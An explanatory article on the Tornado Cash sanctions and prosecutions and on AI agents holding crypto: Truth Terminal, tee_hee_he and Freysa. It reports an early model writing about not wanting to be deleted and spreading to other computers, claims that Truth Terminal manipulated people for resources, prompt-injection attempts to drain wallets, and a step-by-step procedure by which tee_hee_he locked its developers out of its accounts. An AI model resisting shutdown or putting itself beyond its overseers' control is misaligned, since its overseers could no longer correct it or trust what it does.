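Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address.

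The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The listing therefore required a foreign person, some property, and an interest connecting them. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*, the users told the district court in Texas that Tornado Cash was an open-source software project made up of contracts on Ethereum, while the government called it an organisation that ran a mixing service. In 2023 Judge Robert Pitman agreed with the government on all the points the listing required.

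The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision on 26 November 2024 on the question of property alone. Willett, writing for three judges, reasoned that property means something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, though not total control, and the right to exclude other people is an essential part of it. Nobody can stop anyone else from using the pools, so nobody can own them. Even the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from taking out their money.

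The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on the regulations' long list, from bank deposits to patents, is something people can own, so the definition did not help. He also rejected both labels:

- A contract needs at least two parties. With a changeable program, the person who controls it can be one of them, but with the pools a user deals only with code.
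- A service involves human effort. The pools are closer to a tool that people use to perform one.

Pitman had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. The cupcake machine in Ethereum's developer guide is a closer comparison once its author has lost the key, and on Willett's reasoning it would then no longer be anyone's property.

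The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett found that the fees came through the relayer registry, which could be changed and was optional. He found no evidence that Tornado Cash itself, the organisation on the list, received them.

The opinion's statement that smart contracts "do not require validators" is a weak point in its technical account. Validators run every call to every contract, and the refusals that Brownworth and colleagues studied were possible only because they do. In Ethereum's hard fork of 2016, the network's users had also acted together to take money out of a contract that nobody controlled. The claim that nobody can control the pools is therefore too strong, though this probably would not have changed the result, since a power that thousands of people hold jointly and have almost never used is far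 from ownership.

Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of the ruling and left it to Congress to change a law written before the modern internet. The ruling left the Lazarus Group under sanctions. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could list, and its reasoning did not protect contracts that someone could still change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) concluded that a project that keeps the power to upgrade its contracts may expose them to sanctions, and may avoid this by giving that power up. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to discard the power they would need to keep criminals out.

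### The delisting

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the district court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* quotes the Treasury's stated reason, a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. The removal went further than the appeal ruling required. It covered the website as well as the contracts, but Semenov stayed on the list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement by the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group.

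According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury argued that the delisting had given the users everything they could ask for, so the court had nothing left to decide. The users replied that the Treasury could not escape a judgment by delisting the contracts. Without a judgment, a later administration might have listed them again. In April 2025 Pitman entered a judgment that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

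### The cases against Pertsev and Storm

Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev, a Russian citizen living in Amsterdam, within days of the sanctions in August 2022. On 14 May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the court also ordered the seizure of €1.9 million in cryptocurrency and a Porsche.

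The Dutch court gave great weight to the design of Tornado Cash, which the judge, Henrieke Slaar, called "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". According to the translation quoted in CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024), the verdict faulted the service for putting up no barrier to people who wanted to launder criminal assets. Pertsev appealed within two days to the court in 's-Hertogenbosch. He left prison under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare the appeal.

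American authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged Semenov with him. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three charges against Storm, all of them for conspiracy:

- money laundering, by knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion;
- running an unlicensed money transmitting business;
- violating sanctions, by continuing to operate Tornado Cash after August 2022.

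In August 2025, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the second charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two, which carry a combined maximum of about 40 years.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. Such acquittals are rare. At the hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime, and he said it was not. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that this could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, though she also told both sides not to read too much into her questions. Prosecutors had already asked to retry Storm between 5 and 12 October 2026 on the two charges that the jury left undecided. He remained free on $2 million bail.

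Government policy had meanwhile moved in Storm's favour. After the verdict, Matthew Galeotti of the Department of Justice said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralized protocols that merely automate payments between users. Crypto Valley Journal says the prosecution directly contradicts this policy, but the two can be reconciled because prosecutors say Storm did much more than write code. The disagreement is over whether his work on the changeable parts made him the operator of the whole service.

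### Writing the code or running a business around it

American financial regulation usually depends on a person's role. Allen and colleagues trace the charge against Storm to guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-laundering bureau. In 2013 FinCEN distinguished ordinary users of virtual currency from exchangers and administrators, and classed only the last two as money transmitters, which must register and report suspicious payments. In 2019 it added services that anonymize payments to that class, but left out people who merely supply anonymizing software. The charge therefore depends on where the line falls between supplying software and providing a service.

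Allen and colleagues read the Storm and Pertsev cases as basing liability on keeping a service going, regardless of who first wrote its immutable contracts. This fits Storm's case well. Prosecutors say he deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash, and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. He could not have updated the pools after 2020, so for later years the accusation must concern the parts of the service around them. The reading fits Pertsev's case less well, because FinCEN's rules do not apply in the Netherlands and the Dutch judge's remarks about Tornado Cash's nature and design concern what the developers built as much as what they did afterwards.

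In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog, an older kind of mixer that took custody of its customers' coins. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. The dispute in that case was largely over whether the government had found the right man. Tornado Cash's developers are known, so the dispute there is over whether writing it and maintaining what surrounds it amount to running it.

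People who would hold the authors responsible argue that the harm was foreseeable, because a service that accepts money from anyone without checking its source and hides where it goes will attract thieves. They add that the authors could have kept the power to block stolen deposits but chose to destroy it. If giving up control also ended responsibility, any author could avoid liability for a dangerous program by making it unstoppable. Fees strengthen the argument, because someone who earns money from a service while criminals use it has a reason not to look closely.

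This argument is strongest for what the developers did after they knew about the thefts. It is harder to apply to the 2020 decision, which came two years before the thefts the Treasury named. A court would have to ask what the developers could reasonably have expected then, when lawful users also had good reasons to want a mixer nobody could tamper with. A power to block thieves' deposits might also have let someone block a political donation, or given a hacker who stole the key a way into the pools.

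Opponents of the prosecution argue that publishing code is different from operating a service. The developers never held users' money, and the pools run only when a user calls them. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering, which is a large share but hard to reconcile with Slaar's description of a tool meant for criminals. Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, relied on a Supreme Court decision about internet piracy, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove an intention to help with it. Prosecutors answered that Storm's case bore "no resemblance" to that one. Sixty-six organisations, including the exchange Coinbase, have asked the Trump administration to drop the prosecution. Many of them build or invest in similar software, so they have an interest in the outcome.

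Neither position accounts well for the website and the relayer registry. If they were minor conveniences, as Willett's account of the pools suggests, maintaining them may not amount to running a money business. If most customers depended on them, Tornado Cash was in practice a service with operators, even though its vault had none. Willett did not have to settle this, because the users were challenging sanctions on the contracts. The jury that convicted Storm heard evidence about a person's conduct, so its verdict does not conflict with the ruling.

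A rule that bases liability on how much work authors do to run a service puts those who stay to fix the website or warn users at greater risk than those who publish an immutable contract and immediately leave. Yet authors who stay can at least refuse to serve known thieves through the parts they still control. Liability for design would remove the incentive to leave, but it would also reach authors who never earned anything and had no idea who would use their work.

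### Who is the operator when an agent holds the keys?

Allen and colleagues place these disputes within a wider conflict that the legal scholars De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers call "rule of code" versus "rule of law". Under the rule of code, a program does whatever its instructions allow, and no single operator can be forced to make it do otherwise. The rule of law works through courts, which order people to act and punish them if they refuse. Both applied in the Tornado Cash cases, where the pools kept paying anyone with a valid proof while courts punished people who could no longer stop them.

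The survey then asks who the operator would be if an AI agent held its own keys and used them to fund, deploy and run services. The pools' code ran only part of the business. People did the rest, such as improving the website and dealing with relayers, and prosecutors used that work to connect Storm with the service. An agent could do such work itself. Allen and colleagues write that if no human directs the agent's transactions, it is unclear whom enforcement against operators would reach.

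*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, asks who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet, and warns that criminals could use chains of agents to hide who owns the money. It proposes making the company that provides the infrastructure responsible for checking identities and reporting suspicious payments for every agent on its platform. No jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions, but regulators could apply this rule without waiting for a new kind of licence.

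The proposal works best when an agent depends on one company that can see what it does. It is harder to apply when the agent rents computers from many owners, keeps its key in sealed hardware and sends payments directly to other wallets. Each supplier might then say, as Storm's defenders say of him, that it provided a tool and did not run the service. The person who first launched the agent would be easier to identify, but a court would have to decide whether launching it was more like publishing code or opening a business. Allen and colleagues also mention proposals to give blockchain systems legal personality or to settle disputes through arbitration built into the code. Either might give a victim a party to claim against, but a judgment against an agent would be worth little if nobody could make it pay.

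## Truth Terminal (2024): an AI agent with a fortune and a human at the controls

Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, is the best-known AI agent to have had a fortune in its name, but it did not hold the keys to its wallet. It is a language model that posts on the social network X. In October 2024 strangers sent it so much cryptocurrency that commentators called it the first AI millionaire. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet, had a say in which posts appeared, and could switch the model off. Most of the excitement was about GOAT, a memecoin (a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention). An unknown person had created GOAT, and Ayrey could not stop people from trading it.

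### From two chatbots to an X account

Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models. In early 2024 he spent his evenings talking to Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, and coaxing it out of its usual manner as a helpful assistant. To free up his evenings, he set two copies of the model talking to each other indefinitely. According to a 2025 profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires, he prompted one copy to dwell on consciousness and self-awareness and the other to simulate a computer.

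Ayrey published the conversations, about 9,000 in all, on a website called Infinite Backrooms. He told the magazine that about a third of them drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that people on early internet forums used to shock each other.

Ayrey then trained a new model to imitate his side of such conversations, so that it could talk to Claude in his place. He started from Llama 70B, whose weights Meta had released for anyone to download, and trained it further on his exchanges with Claude. A mistake in his code filled the training data with moments when he had asked for something and Claude had refused. As a result, the model became what Pirate Wires calls the "edgelord, teenage version of Andy". Ayrey told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*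 that the training data came to perhaps 500 megabytes.

Truth Terminal ran on Llama, which anyone with a copy of the weights can run without Meta's permission, so no model provider could cut the agent off. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, says the chatbot ran on Claude 3, which would have given Anthropic that power. The more detailed accounts agree on Llama, and the confusion probably comes from the Claude conversations that the training data drew on.

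The X account probably dates from June 2024, although Pirate Wires puts it in July. Know Your Meme records a reply from Ayrey to the account on 17 June, and IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* also describes it as active from mid-June. Ayrey did not identify himself as its creator until mid-July, so for about a month readers could not easily tell whose it was.

### The Andreessen grant

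Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. He publicly asked the agent about its goals and how much money it needed. Squiffs quotes the replies in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. They requested $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up". In July Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant.

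The same exchange included a pitch for a future token that only people who had engaged with the account could buy. Users started replying to the agent constantly in the hope of qualifying, so the account had an audience that expected a coin months before GOAT existed.

Accounts differ on where the wallet address for the grant came from. IBM's article says the AI provided it. An undated Spanish-language column, MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, says the model made up a bitcoin address, and that Ayrey hurriedly created a real wallet and corrected the post before Andreessen paid. The column gives no source for this, though a language model without a wallet could easily produce a string that looks like an address. Its claim that money sent to the invented address would have been lost forever is doubtful, because bitcoin addresses contain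 a built-in check that lets wallet software reject nearly all invented ones.

### Who made GOAT

In the autumn, the agent promised in its posts to keep writing about something called "Goatseus Maximus" until it existed. An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where people can issue memecoins without giving their names, then created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and the agent endorsed it soon afterwards. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on people's talks with chatbots about consciousness and religion, describes the token's creation and the endorsement.

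The endorsement took some prompting from people who stood to gain. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) traces the episode to swarms of bots on X that look for popular jokes and promote new coins named after them. A coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, had failed to take off, but Fi had exchanged posts with Truth Terminal. A user then invited Truth Terminal to post an address on Solana, the blockchain that carries GOAT, to receive some of the new tokens. It replied with one and received nearly two million GOAT.

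People who had bought the token also drew the agent into discussing it, and it eventually posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model produced was an advertisement. He said he would have to rethink how the agent handled posts that mentioned the token.

Some of the press nevertheless credited the agent with the coin. AMBCrypto called GOAT the first memecoin "created independently by an AI agent". The headline of CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* could give the same impression, although the article said that humans had developed the coin. The agent could not have issued it. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the agent could only generate text and memes, not create or trade tokens.

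The agent did supply the name and the joke, and its endorsement made the token famous. Its issuer remains unknown. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he planned to do something similar, but that does not show he made this token.

### What the tokens were worth

GOAT's market capitalisation, the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, was about $4,000 at launch. Squiffs reported that it soon reached $19 million, and Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, put it at just under $300 million the week after the endorsement. Lazar recorded the agent's holding as about 1.93 million GOAT, and the table uses that number to calculate the holding's value as the price moved. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) is the source for the fall on 21 October, and Pirate Wires is the source for the later peak.

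| Date | GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 per token | $1.0 million |
| 21 October | Fell from $0.40 to $0.20, then recovered to $0.33 | $390,000 at the low |
| By 25 October | High of $0.85, then about $0.70 | $1.35 million at $0.70 |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion for all tokens | About $2.5 million |

By late October, GOAT was one of more than 300 kinds of token in the wallet, most of them worthless. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compared the wallet to a billboard. Anyone can send tokens to a public address, and people who look up a famous wallet will see those tokens listed. Many of the agent's "earnings" were therefore tokens that their promoters had sent as advertising.

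For a time, the agent's largest holding was SCOOP. Fans had searched the old conversations between the two Claude models and found an outline of a coin with that name, in which half the supply would go to its inventor. Someone issued the coin and sent that half to the agent's wallet. The tokens were worth more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day.

Nobody could have turned the SCOOP tokens into anything like $7 million. A token's quoted price comes from recent trades, which may be small, and a holder who tries to sell half the supply will run out of buyers long before selling it all. The GOAT holding was easier to sell because it was only about 0.2% of the supply. Lazar thought that by late October the agent could probably have sold it for a good part of its value without moving the price much.

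### Who chose the posts

Ayrey insisted in October 2024 that "truth_terminal wrote all the tweets itself", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Even if this is true, he could still have had a great deal of control over them. A language model picks each word from many possible ones, so one opening can lead to many different posts. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected branches, had the model complete the interesting ones, and worked towards something new. A person who picks one of three continuations five times in a row has chosen among 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible texts without writing any of them.

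Accounts of Ayrey's role differ. IBM's article on the grant says that he approved the agent's posts and decided whom it interacted with. Lazar, writing in late October, says the agent could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it answered. Approving every post gives him more control than filtering out one kind, and the arrangement may have loosened between the two accounts. A correction that X users attached to a post on 20 October described the content as "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024).

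Other accounts left Ayrey out. The blockchain analysis company Arkham (2024) wrote that the agent's X account let it "freely tweet autonomously". Squiffs first called the profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but mentioned the operators behind it at the end. Ayrey's own remarks are better evidence, and they confirm that he held some tweets back. In 2025 he told Pirate Wires that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma because of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

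On 21 October, GOAT lost half its value in a day because traders took a spelling mistake in one of Truth Terminal's posts as a sign that a human was writing. Ayrey replied that a language model imitates the text it is given, and that his model's spelling got worse the more posts from X it had read in a session. The price then partly recovered.

Spelling was a poor test for the traders to use, because a model can misspell words and a human can select a post that has no errors. They also reacted as if Truth Terminal had to be either a machine working alone or a person pretending to be one, although IBM's article had already described a mixture of the two.

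Outsiders also influenced the agent through the posts it read. The Defiant's *Weekly Recap* reported that traders had probably been spamming it with words related to particular memecoins. According to Pirate Wires, the agent once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey could limit this influence, and he eventually added a filter that reduced the agent's dealings with cryptocurrency accounts.

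### Who held the wallet

Ayrey said on 21 October 2024 that he managed the AI's wallet. He planned to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and promised to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent process for deciding what to do with them. The AI had no technical ability to pay anyone. In Lazar's words, it "can only act through Ayrey", who became its agent in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

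This arrangement protected the money. Many people tried to get the agent to send them its tokens through prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. Lazar calls these attempts pointless, because anyone who fooled the model would still have to persuade Ayrey. The model had given endorsements to people who pestered it, so if it had been able to sign payments, it might have emptied its wallet just as readily.

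Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly offered the agent a wallet of its own in October 2024. According to Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?*, the agent's account replied that he should first tell everyone what species Russell was, possibly a reference to Armstrong's dog. Blockworks thought the important step would be letting the agent sign transactions, so that it could trade.

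A new wallet with its key on an ordinary server would have let the agent make payments without asking, but Ayrey could still have taken the money or stopped the program.

Ayrey also had money at stake. He held 1.25 million GOAT, which Lazar valued at over $800,000. Ayrey said that other people had given him the tokens and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He also said he had made no trades since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the agent worked for trading to be fair. But he still chose among the agent's posts and would gain if they raised the price of GOAT, and buyers had to rely on his own account of how he handled that conflict of interest.

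Relying on one person also meant that an attacker could go after him instead of the agent. Pirate Wires reports that someone in Australia hacked Ayrey, swindled token buyers and gambled the money away in online casinos.

### Stopping the agent and stopping the token

In late 2024, the name "Truth Terminal" often referred to the model, the wallet and the token together, though different people could intervene in each.

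| | The agent | Its wallet | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt it | Ayrey; X could suspend the account | Ayrey, by refusing to sign | No single known party |
| Redirect it | Ayrey; users in part, through their posts | Ayrey | Nobody could direct the traders |
| See what it does | Ayrey saw the drafts, the public only the posts | Anyone could read the ledger | Anyone could read the ledger |
| Say whose it was | Ayrey, from mid-July 2024 | In Ayrey's custody | Creator unknown |

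Ayrey had used his off switch on an early version of the model. He told Agnew that this version had produced text about not wanting to be deleted and about feeling sad when he turned it off after playing with it. Pirate Wires reports that it also wrote about getting onto other computers. Producing this text gave the model no way to copy itself or keep itself running.

If Ayrey had permanently switched off the agent in November 2024, the GOAT tokens would have stayed in thousands of other people's wallets. The holders could have kept trading them, since a transfer needed only the holder's signature and Solana's validators to process it. Ayrey had no key that could cancel the tokens and no fund for repaying buyers.

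Ayrey could influence the price. If one spelling mistake could halve it, an announcement that he had written everything himself would probably have done more damage. But a crash is a poor substitute for an off switch, because it harms people who have already bought and does not prevent anyone from buying more. Exchanges could have stopped listing GOAT, which would have made it harder to trade, just as losing its website made Tornado Cash harder to use. Fans and swindlers had also created thousands of other coins inspired by the agent. One of them, Fartcoin, reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, long after Ayrey had first complained about the advertising.

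GOAT needed even less upkeep than Tornado Cash. Its creator could issue it once and do nothing more, because speculators publicized the coin for free and a memecoin has no service to maintain. A court looking for someone who kept the business going would have found many traders and an AI agent whose maker said he had not wanted the coins.

### How autonomous was it?

Researchers have repeated parts of the popular story. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) presents Truth Terminal as the most famous example of an agent using cryptocurrency. It says the agent "was given a crypto wallet" containing GOAT and raised the value to over $1 million through promotion. The figure fits Lazar's numbers for 20 October, and the promotion did happen. But although people associated a wallet with the agent's name, the agent could not make payments from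 it, so the case shows very little about what happens when an agent has access to money.

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* is more careful about who made the token. It also quotes Ayrey's description of the project as a study in the risks of "unsupervised infinite idea generation". "Unsupervised" fits the conversations between the two Claude models, which ran without a person taking part, but fits the X account much less well, because Ayrey supervised what the model published there.

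Truth Terminal lacked even the automated payments that Allen and colleagues say a wallet gives an agent. It comes closest to the lowest of the four levels on Qu and colleagues' scale of independence, where an agent depends on a human sponsor. Its fortune might have covered server bills for a long time, but a person would have had to pay them.

Another claim is that the agent gained its power through persuasion and didn't need keys. A widely shared post in October 2024 described it as a goal-driven model that manipulated people into acting for it and giving it resources, as AI pessimists had predicted. Some evidence supports this. Ayrey told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, Andreessen sent $50,000, and thousands of people bought a token because of its posts.

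The newsletter amistrongeryet replied that the episode was mainly a story about cryptocurrency. Most of the people who sent tokens did so because they wanted the agent to advertise their coins, not because it told them to. Blockworks noted that almost every popular figure in cryptocurrency receives the same flood of tokens. It is also hard to tell who was influencing whom, because traders were coaxing the agent to say what they wanted and Ayrey was choosing among the results. Another newsletter, brainwormsusa, credited the memes and the money to Ayrey and the bot working together, which fits the evidence better than crediting either alone.

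The published posts cannot show whether the model itself was pursuing money, because readers see only the drafts Ayrey selected. Testing that claim would require the model's output before selection. The claim would be stronger if most of the drafts contained requests for resources before any trader had mentioned a coin. If Ayrey picked the drafts with such requests because they were funny, the apparent goal would be partly his.

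### The foundation and the record since

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that he had set up a foundation to hold the agent's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reported that the foundation was meant to protect the project from outside interference. Ayrey called it a short-term solution and aimed to eventually make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. According to CoinGape, he had also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to represent the agent, advocate for it and provide training data.

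On 21 January, after discussions between Ayrey and a finance committee, the foundation sold part of the agent's Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell it in a way that would disturb the market. It used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT as a long-term holding. CoinGape reported at about the same time that an unnamed large trader had exchanged Fartcoin worth $1.2 million for 3.07 million GOAT. That is about $0.39 per GOAT, less than half the high of the previous October.

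Under this arrangement the agent can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, which Pirate Wires calls a step towards legal personhood. Legally, the foundation is the party to those contracts, and its people decide what to sign. Lazar observed in 2024 that law and morality treated an AI agent as software operated by whoever deployed it, and he doubted that the American tax authorities would be impressed by a plan to give an agent legal authority over a wallet. The foundation avoids this problem by placing a recognised legal entity between the agent and its money. It spreads control among several people, who may restrain one another better than Ayrey could restrain himself, but humans still hold all of it.

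By 2025 Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was inviting people to talk with the model in a private forum, hoping to train it to behave more kindly. In many of these conversations the model offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. He hoped it would eventually invest in his company and sit on the board. If it invested, he would be on both sides of the deal unless the foundation's other members made the decision without him.

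Reliable figures for 2026 are scarce. The MDZ column, which was online in June 2026, puts the agent's earnings at $66 million and claims that it cannot spend a cent because the law is not ready for it. The column gives no source or date for the total, and an undated figure means little when the wallet's largest holding once lost over a third of its value in a day. The claim about spending is wrong as worded. The foundation had sold tokens in January 2025 and, by Ayrey's account, could afford to hire staff, make grants and buy processors. The column itself says that the agent's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000 from Andreessen's grant.

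The agent could not spend money without a person involved. To change that, Ayrey and the foundation would have to give the key to software that none of them could override. The makers of two other agents, tee_hee_he and Freysa, set out to do this in 2024.

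## tee_hee_he and Freysa (2024): agents their makers tried to put beyond their own control

On 29 October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain groups Teleport and Flashbots launched tee_hee_he, an agent on X. They designed it so that they could not log in to its account or spend its money during its first week. Freysa, released on 22 November, guarded a prize fund. Strangers paid to try to persuade it to hand the money over, and one succeeded.

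### How a trusted execution environment works

The host of an ordinary rented server can usually read an agent's private key through the operating system or the hypervisor, the software beneath it that divides one machine among several customers. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, the processor prevents both layers from reading or changing the program's memory. Most mobile phones contain a TEE, according to Allen and colleagues, to protect data such as that used to recognise the owner's face. tee_hee_he used Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.

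Isolation lets a program create a private key that no person has ever known. The program picks the key at random inside the sealed memory, works out the matching blockchain address and publishes only the address. People can then send money there, but only the program can sign a payment. If a developer had made the key elsewhere and copied it in, nobody else could check whether the developer had kept a copy.

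Outsiders still need to know that the program really does this and does not, for example, email the key to its author. Remote attestation lets them check:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software and settings. Changing one character of the code gives a different fingerprint.
2. The program asks for a signed statement, called a quote. It contains the fingerprint, details of the hardware's configuration and a short message that the program supplies.
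3. An outsider builds the program from its published source code, computes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the quote.
4. The outsider checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer.

A match shows which code is running, but not whether the code is safe. The quote would still match if the published program had a function for leaking its key. Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer. Allen and colleagues, one of whom works at Teleport, point out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid quotes for a fake enclave.

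Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders can't read the program's secrets), integrity (nobody can tamper with the program) and availability (the program keeps running). An enclave offers only the first two, so the machine's owner can still unplug it.

### How tee_hee_he took over its accounts

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* uses Truth Terminal to explain the problem the agent's makers wanted to fix. Truth Terminal's operator might pass on the model's words faithfully, but anyone who can log in to an account can also post from it. The makers called this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

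The wallet was easy, since the program could generate an Ethereum key in the enclave. The X account was harder because people had to open it, and X's procedure for lost passwords could have given it back to them. The handover went like this:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account at a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that the account had none, then replaced the password with a random one.
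2. It logged in to X, set a new random password there and made the email account the contact address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended every existing session so that no developer could stay logged in on another device.
4. It obtained an access token, a credential for posting through X's programming interface. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

The program requested its quote immediately after changing the password and put the name of the X account in the message. The published code could produce such a quote only after taking over the account, so readers who trusted Intel and had checked the code could conclude that the developers no longer had the password.

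Few readers could have done all of this, because they would have needed the source code, the packaged program and the image of the virtual machine. The makers published their code, but their post still has "TODO" in three places where links to the quote and the packaged software should be.

### What the quote showed about who was writing

Andy Ayrey chose which of Truth Terminal's drafts to publish, but tee_hee_he's makers described a program that posted on a timer without anyone choosing among its drafts. At one post every half hour, it would publish 336 posts a week. The account is therefore better evidence than Truth Terminal of what a model writes when nobody selects its posts.

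The makers still influenced the posts, since they had written the program and chosen the model. The model also ran outside the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes them on to models run by many providers, and the makers acknowledged that they were "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter". If someone there had rewritten the model's answers, the program would have posted the altered text and the quote would have looked the same. The quote was good evidence that the makers weren't typing the posts, but not that the words came unaltered from a particular model.

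*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study based on interviews with builders of such agents, credits the project with showing "economic self-sustainability". The makers themselves wrote that the agent could send and receive ether, but they reported no income and did not say that it paid for its own server.

### Who could still intervene

Several parties could have stopped or influenced the agent during its first week, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

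| Who | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The makers, and anyone else in charge of the machine | Stop the virtual machine or cut the power | Read the passwords or the key; change the program |
| X | Suspend the account or cancel the access token | Spend the ether |
| The email provider | Probably reset the email password and use it to reach the X account | Spend the ether |
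| OpenRouter and the model's provider | Refuse requests, read them or change the answers | Read the passwords or the key |

The makers acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the single machine involved. This would have stopped new posts but left the old ones online. Without the password, the makers could not have deleted a libellous post and would have had to ask X to remove it.

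If the makers had cut the power, they might also have lost the wallet. They mentioned no backup of the Ethereum key, and a key stored only in the enclave's working memory would have been erased. Any ether at that address would then have been stuck, like the money in the Parity wallets.

One developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents would collapse if they lost their data feeds or access to outside services. Another, speaking of a token that a stranger had launched, said "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". This is a developer's opinion, not a court's, but it shows that builders who give up an agent's keys may still expect to be held responsible because they control whether it runs.

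A stranger also created a memecoin for tee_hee_he, called $TEE. It appeared 34 minutes after the makers announced the project, according to a timeline by Phala, the company behind the software that hosted the agent. As with GOAT, switching off the agent would not have removed the token.

A later experiment tied an agent much more tightly to its key but still left it dependent on its host's operator. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain and computed its small neural network from its private key. Solana's validators rejected any update from a different network, so nobody could swap in another model under the same identity. The agent ran for 2.36 days, during which its host computer had to resume it twice. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator of a single host can still halt or seize such an agent.

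### Getting the account back after seven days

The makers planned to lock themselves out for only seven days after launch. On 5 November, the program would print the account credentials in a log that a human administrator could read. The administrator could then take back the account or hand it to another AI. The makers published their description on the day of the launch, so it does not cover what happened at the end of the week.

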